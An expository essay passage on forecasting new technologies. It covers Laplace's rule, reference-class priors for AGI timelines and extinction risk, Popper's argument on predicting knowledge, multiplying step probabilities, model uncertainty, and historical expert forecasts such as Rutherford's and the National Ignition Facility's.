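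The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived an exact rule for such cases. It assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before any trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails, given n failures so far, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore

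1/(n + 2)

After five decades without a Korean war, this gives a chance of 1/7, or 14%, that one will occur in the next decade. For a technology that people have tried and failed to build for sixty years, it gives a chance of 1/62, or 1.6%, of success in the next year. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), so the technology's chance over the next twenty years is 20/81, or 25%.

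These answers treat a year as a trial, but a forecaster could instead count research projects, or increases in computing power if the technology depends on computation. Suppose the sixty years contained 600 projects and the field has grown so much that it will start 60 more next year. Suppose also that the total computing power used on the problem has doubled thirty times and will double again next year. The same history then gives four different chances of success in the coming year:

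| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials next year | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| A research project | 600 | 60 | 9.1% |
| A doubling of total computing | 30 | 1 | 3.1% |
| A fixed small amount of computing | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

In the last row, the coming year contains as many trials as the whole past, so the chance of success is about one half however long the record of failure. The estimates in the table differ mostly because effort is growing. If the field had always run ten projects a year and ran ten more next year, counting projects would give 10/611, or 1.6%, the same as counting years. When effort is growing, choosing what to count as a trial means assuming a theory of what produces success, and we can't tell from the record of failures which theory is right.

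Laplace's starting assumption is also too generous. The rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. Applied at the start of the sixty years, with each year as a trial, it would have given a 60/61 chance, or 98%, of success within that time, whatever the goal was. With monthly trials, it would have given a 12/13 chance of success in the first year.

The rule also gives no weight to the possibility that the goal is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving that possibility a probability of one half, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p, as Laplace did. Sixty failures are certain if the goal is impossible and have a probability of 1/61 otherwise. After seeing them, she should give a probability of only 1/62 to the goal being possible. Her chance of success next year is then 1/62 × 1/62, or 1 in 3,844. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 62 after the same failures, so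 the two forecasts differ by a factor of 62 because of their starting assumptions.

### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering particular evidence. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report that modified Laplace's method to get a prior for when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Davidson called his priors semi-informative because they left out most of what people knew about AI, including how capable existing systems were. They used only facts such as when the research began, how fast the effort was growing and how often comparable efforts had succeeded.

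Davidson's main change was to replace Laplace's first-trial chance of 1/2 with a much lower one. If the first trial has a chance of 1/k, the chance after n failures is 1/(k + n), and Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. Davidson favoured a first-trial chance of about 1/300 for yearly trials. He counted from 1956, when AI became a field of research, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures and the chance for the next year was 1/364. The chance of success in the sixteen years to 2036 is about 4%. Dividing each year into twelve monthly trials, each starting at 1/3,600, gives almost the same answer, so the length of a trial no longer matters.

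Growth in effort still matters, so Davidson tried several definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and another was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop AI. Using percentages avoids the result in the last row of the table, where each fixed amount of computing counts equally. Both quantities were growing quickly, so these definitions gave higher probabilities than counting years. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. These figures, now of historical interest, show what the method gave in 2021, before ChatGPT, with most of the evidence about AI deliberately left out.

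The method also depends on reference classes. Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the estimate comes mostly from the initial 1/300. Davidson chose that number by looking at classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and well-known mathematical conjectures. With yearly trials, a first-trial chance of 1/100 would have given about 9% by 2036, and 1/1,000 about 1.5%. The forecaster still has to choose the classes, but Davidson's method makes that choice explicit and shows how much the forecast depends on it.

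### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Reference classes can also give a prior for what a technology would do if it worked. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of them for the risk that AGI more capable than people would cause human extinction. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He called the exercise rough and the results a starting point.

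One class, that of more intelligent newcomers, shows how such a wide range arises. After humans spread across the world, about half the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out. If humans are the only comparable newcomer, the base rate of extinction for other species is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no species that the other seven had wiped out. Averaging the same extinctions over all eight great apes gives 6.25%, and averaging them over the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

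Another class was past inventions that had seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff needed a rule like Laplace's. He used a starting assumption that gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases, which is about half of Laplace's figure when n is large. Applying it to individual inventions and to whole categories of invention gave results from 0.61% to 6.33%. The formula gives the lower figure for 81 cases and roughly the higher one for seven, so the number of harmless cases again depended on what counted as a trial. The record has another weakness, because no one would be alive to record an extinction.

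Known threats such as asteroids and supernovae gave much lower figures, at most 0.056% over fifty years. Across all the classes, individual estimates ran from zero to 67%. Freitas-Groff got the narrower range by weighting the classes by how informative he thought they were, with most weight on intelligent species. The result also depended on the method of averaging. The ordinary mean, which the largest estimates dominate, was about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives more influence to the very small ones, was about 0.03%.

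The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that estimates like this range are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. One of his examples is a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within fifty years. But the pattern held over three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend line curved slightly downward, the answer would be a thousand times smaller. The data for AGI are much worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AI has no suitable reference class.

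titotal also warns against treating ignorance as a reason for a moderate probability. He imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The same warning applies to Freitas-Groff's lower limit. Weak evidence does not by itself show that a risk is at least 1 in 10,000.

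Freitas-Groff defends reference classes by arguing that some are more plausible than others even when there are many, and that laying them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Someone who expects catastrophe, for example, has to rely on what humans did to other animals. One of titotal's own examples also supports using reference classes, because it shows how unstable people's guesses are without them. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The gap between those two medians is much wider than a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

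The range is too wide to rank AGI against other dangers, but it does count against near-certainty of extinction and, less strongly, of survival. It excludes a starting estimate of 90% for extinction. Its low end, 1 in 10,000, means being 99.99% sure that AGI will not cause extinction by 2070, which most people would call near-certainty. At that end, the range excludes only more extreme confidence in survival, such as a one-in-a-million estimate for extinction, and only for someone who accepts Freitas-Groff's classes and weights.

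A prior also needs adjusting, and Freitas-Groff suggests doing this by asking how strongly each argument should shift the odds. To become 90% sure that extinction is coming, a person who starts at 1 in 6 needs evidence that is 45 times as probable if it is coming as if it is not. If she starts at 1 in 10,000, she needs evidence about 90,000 times as probable. To move from 1 in 6 down to 1 in 10,000, she needs evidence about 2,000 times as probable if extinction is not coming as if it is. Adding more reference classes is unlikely to supply evidence that strong, so anyone confident in either direction has to rely on an argument about how the technology works.

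## Arguments that an approach must fail or will succeed

Karl Popper claimed in 1957 that, for strictly logical reasons, nobody can predict the future course of history, because nobody can predict what people will discover. He was attacking historicism, which he defined as the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or patterns beneath it. But a new technology depends on new knowledge at least as directly as a revolution does. If Popper's argument works against Marxist predictions of revolution, it should also make it unreasonable to be confident that a new technology will succeed or that it will fail.

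Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets the argument out in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of history can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
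5. So historicists are aiming at something they cannot achieve.

Few people would deny that knowledge influences history, and Popper thought that even those who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to accept it. As he acknowledged, his argument rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that new knowledge can influence them. An economist can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

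According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that scientific predictions typically have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". To predict Y unconditionally, a scientist must add that X will happen. Long-term unconditional predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, such as the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. The superconductivity formula that Gao and colleagues used is also conditional. To forecast a superconductor from it, a scientist must add that a metal with the right vibrations exists and that somebody will make it.

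The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper argued briefly that no one can, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet: if someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his short argument was not a proof. He also offered a longer one, intended to prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it gets the answer only after the event. He extended this to societies of people who predict one another.

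Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. A professor could be just as certain that his students don't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, because the article also accepts that future discoveries will probably surprise us. Its more serious objection is that we may still know some important things about the future even if we cannot know them all.

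### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defends Popper's claim with an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, a man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since a forecaster must explain the concept to predict it, and explaining it amounts to inventing it.

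MacIntyre restricts this argument to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. The restriction excludes many technologies. "A superconductor that works at room temperature" also combines familiar ideas, and people have used the phrase for decades without making one. If the material needs a radically new concept, that concept would be the mechanism that makes it work.

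Describing a device is often much easier than inventing it, and the wheel is an example. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the hard part was connecting a stationary platform to a turning cylinder, not imagining a cylinder rolling on its edge. Nobody managed to make that connection until about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals. The man in MacIntyre's story mentions the axle only with a "perhaps", and he could have described the rest of the wheel and left the hard part for someone else to invent.

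MacIntyre also imagines a computer program that studies the history of mathematics and names some unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. Such a program, he argues, would need a mechanical method for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to think that no such method exists for arithmetic. But Church's result concerns a method that gives the right answer for every statement. A program that names only some statements, and is sometimes wrong, does not need one. Even without such a method, a mathematician can reasonably expect a colleague to finish a nearly complete proof by the summer.

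### Predicting a solution without knowing it

People can sometimes predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Mises Wire gives the example of people at the beginning of the twentieth century who foresaw television but had no idea how to build a set. Similarly, a chemist who sends a new compound to be weighed and measured can predict that she will know its density by Friday, but not what it will be. This is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, but Popper's proof does not rule it out, because she does not claim to know the result in advance.

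Her prediction is reasonable because she can describe the problem without describing the answer, she knows that an answer exists, since every solid has a density, and she knows a method that will find it by Friday. The people who foresaw television had a clear description and some reason to think a solution existed, since the telephone already carried sound over wires, but they had little evidence about when anyone would find it. Someone who predicts a room-temperature superconductor based on an unknown mechanism has only a description of the problem. Ching-Wu Chu's plan to preserve a high-pressure superconductor falls in between, because it includes a method, but nobody knows whether any material will respond to it as he hopes.

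This reply doesn't answer all of Popper's argument. A forecaster who predicts a solution without knowing it cannot say what it will cost, which materials it will need or what else people will do with it. These details hardly matter for a prediction about a compound's density, but they can determine whether anyone uses a technology. Also, nobody can predict the solution to a problem that nobody has thought of. MacIntyre points out that before Alan Turing proved the theorem behind much of modern computing in the 1930s, nobody could have rationally predicted the proof, or therefore the later work that depended on it. Richard McDonough defends a limited form of the argument, as a refutation of certain kinds of historicism that claim to be scientific.

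The argument also applies to pessimists. Someone who predicts that nobody will ever find a way to do something is predicting what people will not learn. If she cannot know what people will learn, she usually cannot know this either. To justify her prediction, she needs a fact that will remain true whatever people learn.

### What an impossibility proof rules out

The conservation of energy rules out every machine that would produce more energy than it takes in, including those that nobody has thought of yet. A patent examiner can therefore reject a design for such a machine without studying its arrangement of wheels and magnets.

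An objection to one design has a much smaller scope, because it can be completely correct even if the goal is still achievable. Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* considers a critic of the Montgolfier or Wright brothers who said that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's. The critic would have been right about that, since balloons and propeller planes do not fly like birds, but wrong to add that people would never fly. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford similarly dismissed atomic power altogether because bombarding atoms with particles was inefficient.

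In general, a technology needs only one workable approach to succeed. Branwen calls a goal disjunctive if any of several methods could achieve it, and a system conjunctive if every part has to work. Vacuum tubes could not keep shrinking, but computers did, because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors. In virtual reality, a graphics chip cannot easily draw a very sharp image for each eye, but designers can have it draw sharply only the part of the scene that the user is looking at. In both cases a critic could correctly identify a limit but wrongly assume that no one could get around it.

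Some arguments seem to prove that an approach must fail but actually prove something else. One of Branwen's examples is protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Computer scientists believe no program can solve mathematical versions of this problem quickly and exactly in every case. But biologists need only good predictions for proteins that occur in living things, and the AI system AlphaFold now provides many of them. The mathematics was correct, but the argument for failure depended on the false assumption that a useful program must handle the worst case.

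Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, illustrates the difference between a good disproof and a bad one. Branwen thinks a good disproof would show that death destroys the important information in the brain within minutes or hours, since no later technique could recover it. A bad one would multiply a 10% chance of dying in hospital by 10% chances that the freezing is quick, that the storage company survives, and that doctors can regrow a healthy body. The product is 0.01%, but people can also die elsewhere, another company can take over the storage, and regrowing a body may not be the only good outcome.

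Sometimes an objection to one step defeats a whole approach because there is no way around that step. Branwen compares two proposed ways to produce human genomes with chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the reproductive cycle many times in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again. There is probably only one effective procedure for this, so if it fails, the approach fails. Genome synthesis would assemble the DNA from scratch, and chemists have several ways to do that. Branwen expects genome synthesis to arrive first, although embryo selection had a large head start.

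Branwen's advice causes a problem if people apply it without limit, because then no failed design counts as evidence against the goal. A company that sells one design gains nothing if a rival achieves the same goal another way, so its investors should worry about objections to that design. Similarly, a sound argument that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence would leave open whether some other kind of AI could.

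### Why the absence of a forbidding law is weak evidence

Optimists make a matching mistake when they infer that people will achieve something because no law of nature forbids it. The absence of such a law removes one reason to expect failure, but success still requires a design, a material and someone to do the work. An outcome can also be possible but very unlikely, such as a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order. Gao and colleagues thought a conventional superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure extremely unlikely, although they knew of no law against it.

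The argument from many possible routes can involve the same mistake. People may imagine many routes to a goal when none of them work. Branwen's main examples are all successes: flight, the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the light bulb. Alchemists tried hundreds of recipes for turning lead into gold, and after each failure they had another to try. But every recipe was chemical, and chemical reactions do not change one element into another. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators, so the goal was possible, but no chemical recipe could have reached it.

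### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Simple arithmetic supports both the pessimist who counts necessary steps and the optimist who counts routes. Suppose an approach needs five steps, and each has a 0.7 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

Someone can therefore think that every step will probably work and still expect the approach to fail.

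Now suppose there are three such approaches and they are independent, which means that learning the fate of one tells us nothing about the others. Each fails with a probability of 0.832, so all three fail with a probability of 0.832³, or 0.58. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.58 = 0.42

The two extra routes raise the chance of reaching the goal from about one in six to more than two in five. For this reason, the Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of obtaining material for a bomb.

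In practice, routes to the same goal often have steps in common. If all three routes depend on the same step and it turns out to be impossible, they fail together. The chance of success then depends on how many of the five steps are shared:

| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| One | 0.39 |
| Two | 0.35 |
| Three | 0.30 |
| Four | 0.23 |
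| All five | 0.17 |

Sharing one ordinary step lowers the chance of success only slightly, because that step has a 0.7 chance of working. The gain from having several routes disappears if the shared step is the decisive obstacle. Suppose each route consists of four routine steps that are certain to work and one hard step with a 0.17 chance of working. If the hard step is different in each route, the chance of success is still 0.42. If it is the same in every route, the chance is 0.17 however many routes there are. The chance of success can never exceed the chance of overcoming an obstacle that all the routes share.

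A laboratory that wants to preserve a high-pressure superconductor might gain little from trying ten similar hydrides. Although their compositions differ, each must keep its structure at room temperature after the pressure is released, and whatever destroys one may destroy them all. The laboratory might do better to spend part of the money searching for materials that never need high pressure.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

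In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for transformative AGI, which they defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that people have deployed at scale. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Each of their estimates below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded, and the running product shows how the total probability falls.

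| What must happen by 2043 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
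| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it 80% likely that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computing power. They judged existing hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold within fifteen years. Even a 100-fold improvement would leave hardware about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so this step would succeed mainly if AGI needed much less computation than a brain does.

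Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is almost bound to produce a low probability. The ten probabilities would have to average about 79% for their product to reach even 10%, but people tend to give moderate probabilities to anything that sounds uncertain. Someone who gives 80% to every step gets 33% with five steps, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. If she splits each step in two without raising the individual estimates, the forecast falls even though nothing about the technology has changed.

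Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives too low an estimate if it leaves out other routes to the technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose steps that don't assume any particular algorithm. This answers much of the objection, but some of the steps still don't look necessary. An AGI that learned a skill as slowly as a person could still be useful, because its owners could copy it once it had learned, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. Slow learning would make the 2043 deadline harder to meet, but not impossible. War doesn't always delay a technology either, since the Manhattan Project was a wartime programme.

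The remaining objection is that the steps depend on each other. Each estimate must assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and it is hard to imagine fully a world where they have. If AGI already existed and was cheap to run, it could help design robots and chip factories, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They assumed much faster construction of factories and power plants than they otherwise would have, and a higher risk of war and regulation. Multiplying the estimates cannot show whether they allowed for enough, which is a matter of judgement.

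Progress since 2023 bears most directly on the first three steps. AI systems now do programming and research tasks that take skilled people hours, which is a reason to give the algorithms step a probability above 60%. Developers also train models by trial and error in many simulated environments at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had named simulation and parallel training as ways to achieve fast learning, though this works better for software than for physical skills. A model can often do a task it is capable of for less than a person would charge. But the 16% for cost refers to a system that can do nearly all valuable work, and nobody has built one, so its running cost can't be measured.

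Because the total is a product, treating the algorithms as certain raises it from 0.4% to 0.7%. Treating fast learning as certain too raises it to 1.7%, and doing the same for low running costs raises it to about 10%. So someone who thinks AI developers have nearly completed the first three steps, and who accepts the other seven estimates, should put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at about 10%. To reach a much higher figure, she would also have to disagree with the estimates for robots, factories, regulation or war.

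### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone could accept all ten estimates and still doubt the 0.4%, because the list of steps could itself be mistaken. This is model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind a forecast is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include it. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability that the event will happen if her argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

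P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability of X if it is flawed. The formula averages the two, weighted by the chances that the argument is sound or flawed.

Suppose a critic argues that an approach has a 0.1% chance of success. She is 90% confident that her argument is sound, and if it is flawed, she would give the approach a 20% chance. Her overall probability should be

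0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209

This is about 2%, or about twenty times her original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that her argument is wrong. To keep her forecast at 0.1%, a critic must be far more than 90% sure of her argument, or think that the approach would almost certainly fail even if the argument were wrong.

The same calculation lowers the estimate of a confident optimist. Suppose his argument gives the approach a 99.9% chance of success, he is 90% confident that the argument is sound, and he would also give 20% if it were flawed. His overall probability should be

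0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.919

The optimist can still expect success, but his estimated chance of failure has risen from 0.1% to about 8%. Both forecasts remain far from 50%, so the formula still allows confident predictions. But the two arguments contradict each other, so the critic and the optimist cannot both be justified in having 90% confidence in their own. If each lowered that confidence to 50%, the critic's forecast of success would be about 10% and the optimist's about 60%.

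Ord and colleagues wrote about catastrophes rather than inventions. In one of their examples, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They note that the same correction lowers very high estimates. It hardly affects moderate ones. For example, a small chance of error might move 10% to 10.001%.

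To judge whether an argument is sound, they divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Someone who is 97% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 98% sure of the calculations should be about 90% sure of the whole. Ord and colleagues have a historical failure for each part:

- Lord Kelvin worked out from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which adds heat, so the theory was incomplete.
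- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of an argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider used about thirty steps to conclude that the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. They corrected it and still concluded that the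 risk was tiny, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

The hardest number to justify is the approach's chance of success if the argument is flawed. It should be whatever a forecaster would believe without the argument, based on trends, past cases and any other arguments she has. The 20% in the example is invented and would be far too high for many proposals. If an approach would have a 0.1% chance even without the critic's argument, doubting that argument would not change her 0.1% forecast. titotal's warning about Yellowstone applies here too, because ignorance of an approach is no reason to give it 20%.

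The contest judges' own probabilities for transformative AGI ranged from about 10% to 45%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew when they wrote. This range gives a rough idea of what someone might forecast if their framework turned out to be flawed. Suppose she would give 20% in that case. She can then keep her overall forecast below 1% only if she is at least 97% sure the framework is sound. If she is 80% sure, her forecast is about 4%. That is still well below the judges' range, so the essay would have lowered her forecast a good deal, but not to the figure in its title.

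A second argument can reduce model uncertainty but never remove it. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. It gave three arguments that they would not, each in case the one before it was wrong, so someone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt all three. The first was that any such black hole would decay almost at once. The second was that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, which it would have to lose to be dangerous. The third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

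The critic of the untried approach can likewise look for a second argument that its chance of success is only 0.1%. If she is also 90% sure of that argument, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Her overall estimate of the chance of success falls from about 2% to 0.3%. But arguments can share a weakness, just as routes can share an obstacle. If both of hers rely on the same database of known compounds, and the database leaves out the compound that works, both will be wrong.

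## How experts' verdicts on new technologies have turned out

Someone who cannot judge an argument about superconductors or AI hardware can still ask how often the people who make such arguments are right. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, thinks eminent scientists have a poor record when they call a technology impossible or very distant. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that their denials should make us sceptical of a technology, but that we should not "bet our lives against it". His evidence includes three cases that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

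### Three famous dismissals

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. If an atom hit by one neutron released energy and two more neutrons, those two could set off two more atoms, and the reaction would keep itself going.

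In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Less than four years later, Fermi ran the first one at the University of Chicago.

Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother Orville flew in 1903.

A researcher working with Convergence Analysis checked these stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, and concluded that each is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the researcher's material came from Ord's own footnotes.

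Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard so much that he looked for a way to prove it wrong. His idea of a nuclear chain reaction was not about to appear anyway, so the fact that it came soon after the remark is less embarrassing for Rutherford. Historians also dispute the exact date of the idea and how much Szilard had worked out. He still needed an element that would behave as he hoped, and nobody knew of one until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. Ord mentions a suggestion that Rutherford knew better and was trying to hide a possible weapon.

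When someone asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi may have been well calibrated even though the possibility came true, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. We would need a fair selection of his other forecasts to find out.

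The only evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, when he was famous for having flown. He may have invented the remark, or remembered it as more striking than it was. If he said it, he said it privately to his brother, perhaps in a bad mood after a disappointing season.

Readers of the reply defended Ord and Yudkowsky in the comments. One argued that the Rutherford story supports their case, because nobody could have predicted that a dismissal would provoke the discovery it ruled out. If expert dismissals regularly did this, they would be worse than useless as a guide to danger. The researcher partly accepted the point. Another reader said an expert who thinks "ten per cent" and says "remote" misleads the public as badly as one who is wrong. Fermi also thought failure much more likely than success, which suggests most of the information he needed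 did not exist yet. A third complained that people can find an excuse for almost any failed prediction, and doubted that these three had worse flaws than the average prediction of the twentieth century.

The objection about Fermi's wording seems right to me only if we separate two uses of the story. The story is weak evidence that Fermi judged the physics badly, but good evidence that a listener should ask an expert for a number, because most people would take "remote" to mean far less than 10%. Rabi had a different objection, since he accepted the 10% estimate but disputed what one should do about it.

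Yudkowsky also draws a lesson from the fact that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. But governments had kept the work secret, and Harry Truman did not hear of it while he was vice-president. The public's surprise shows how well wartime secrecy worked, and is little evidence of how accurate informed experts' forecasts are.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

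In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the facts he needs but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wrights flew that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group because Rutherford had not allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start.

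The distinction has some practical use. An engineer in 1902 could have found the gap in Newcomb's argument, but nobody in 1933 could have checked Rutherford's against the splitting of uranium, because it had not yet been discovered. This is another form of Popper's point about future knowledge. The only defence against a failure of imagination is to leave some probability for undiscovered facts.

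It is hard to say how much to reserve, and Clarke's own lists don't help much. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces his list of inventions that people had expected long before anyone could make them. It includes cars, submarines and telephones, but also levitation, invisibility, teleportation and communication with the dead, which have never come. By contrast, no one had imagined X-rays before they were discovered.

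Both of Clarke's categories describe people who expected too little. People also make confident mistakes by promising too much, as in a well-documented case involving a laser in California.

### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility is a laser laboratory that the US Department of Energy built at Livermore. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder until it fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast the surface off a fuel capsule about two millimetres wide, and the recoil crushes the hydrogen inside until its nuclei fuse. In 1997, a committee of the National Research Council defined ignition there as fusion that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

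Hydrogen bombs had already shown that fusion can ignite, but it was not known whether or when lasers could achieve this on a laboratory scale. The US Department of Energy finished building the National Ignition Facility in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion and planned to reach ignition there by the end of September 2012. The department's evidence included detailed computer simulations of the implosion, which researchers had compared with results from smaller lasers and underground nuclear tests. But in 2005 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had said that success in the first attempts, then planned for 2010, was possible but unlikely.

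The laser had not achieved ignition by the end of September 2012, and the experiments had fallen well short of what the simulations predicted. That December the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the facility, told Congress it was too early to say whether the laser could achieve ignition. Its 2016 review of the programme was more pessimistic. The reviewers thought ignition was unlikely within one or two years and uncertain within five. They added that the question was no longer when the facility would achieve ignition in its existing configuration, but whether it would.

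By then the researchers were trying other designs, including capsules made of diamond instead of plastic. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. They tried to repeat it over the following months and got at most about half as much energy. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15. The Department of Energy announced the result eight days later.

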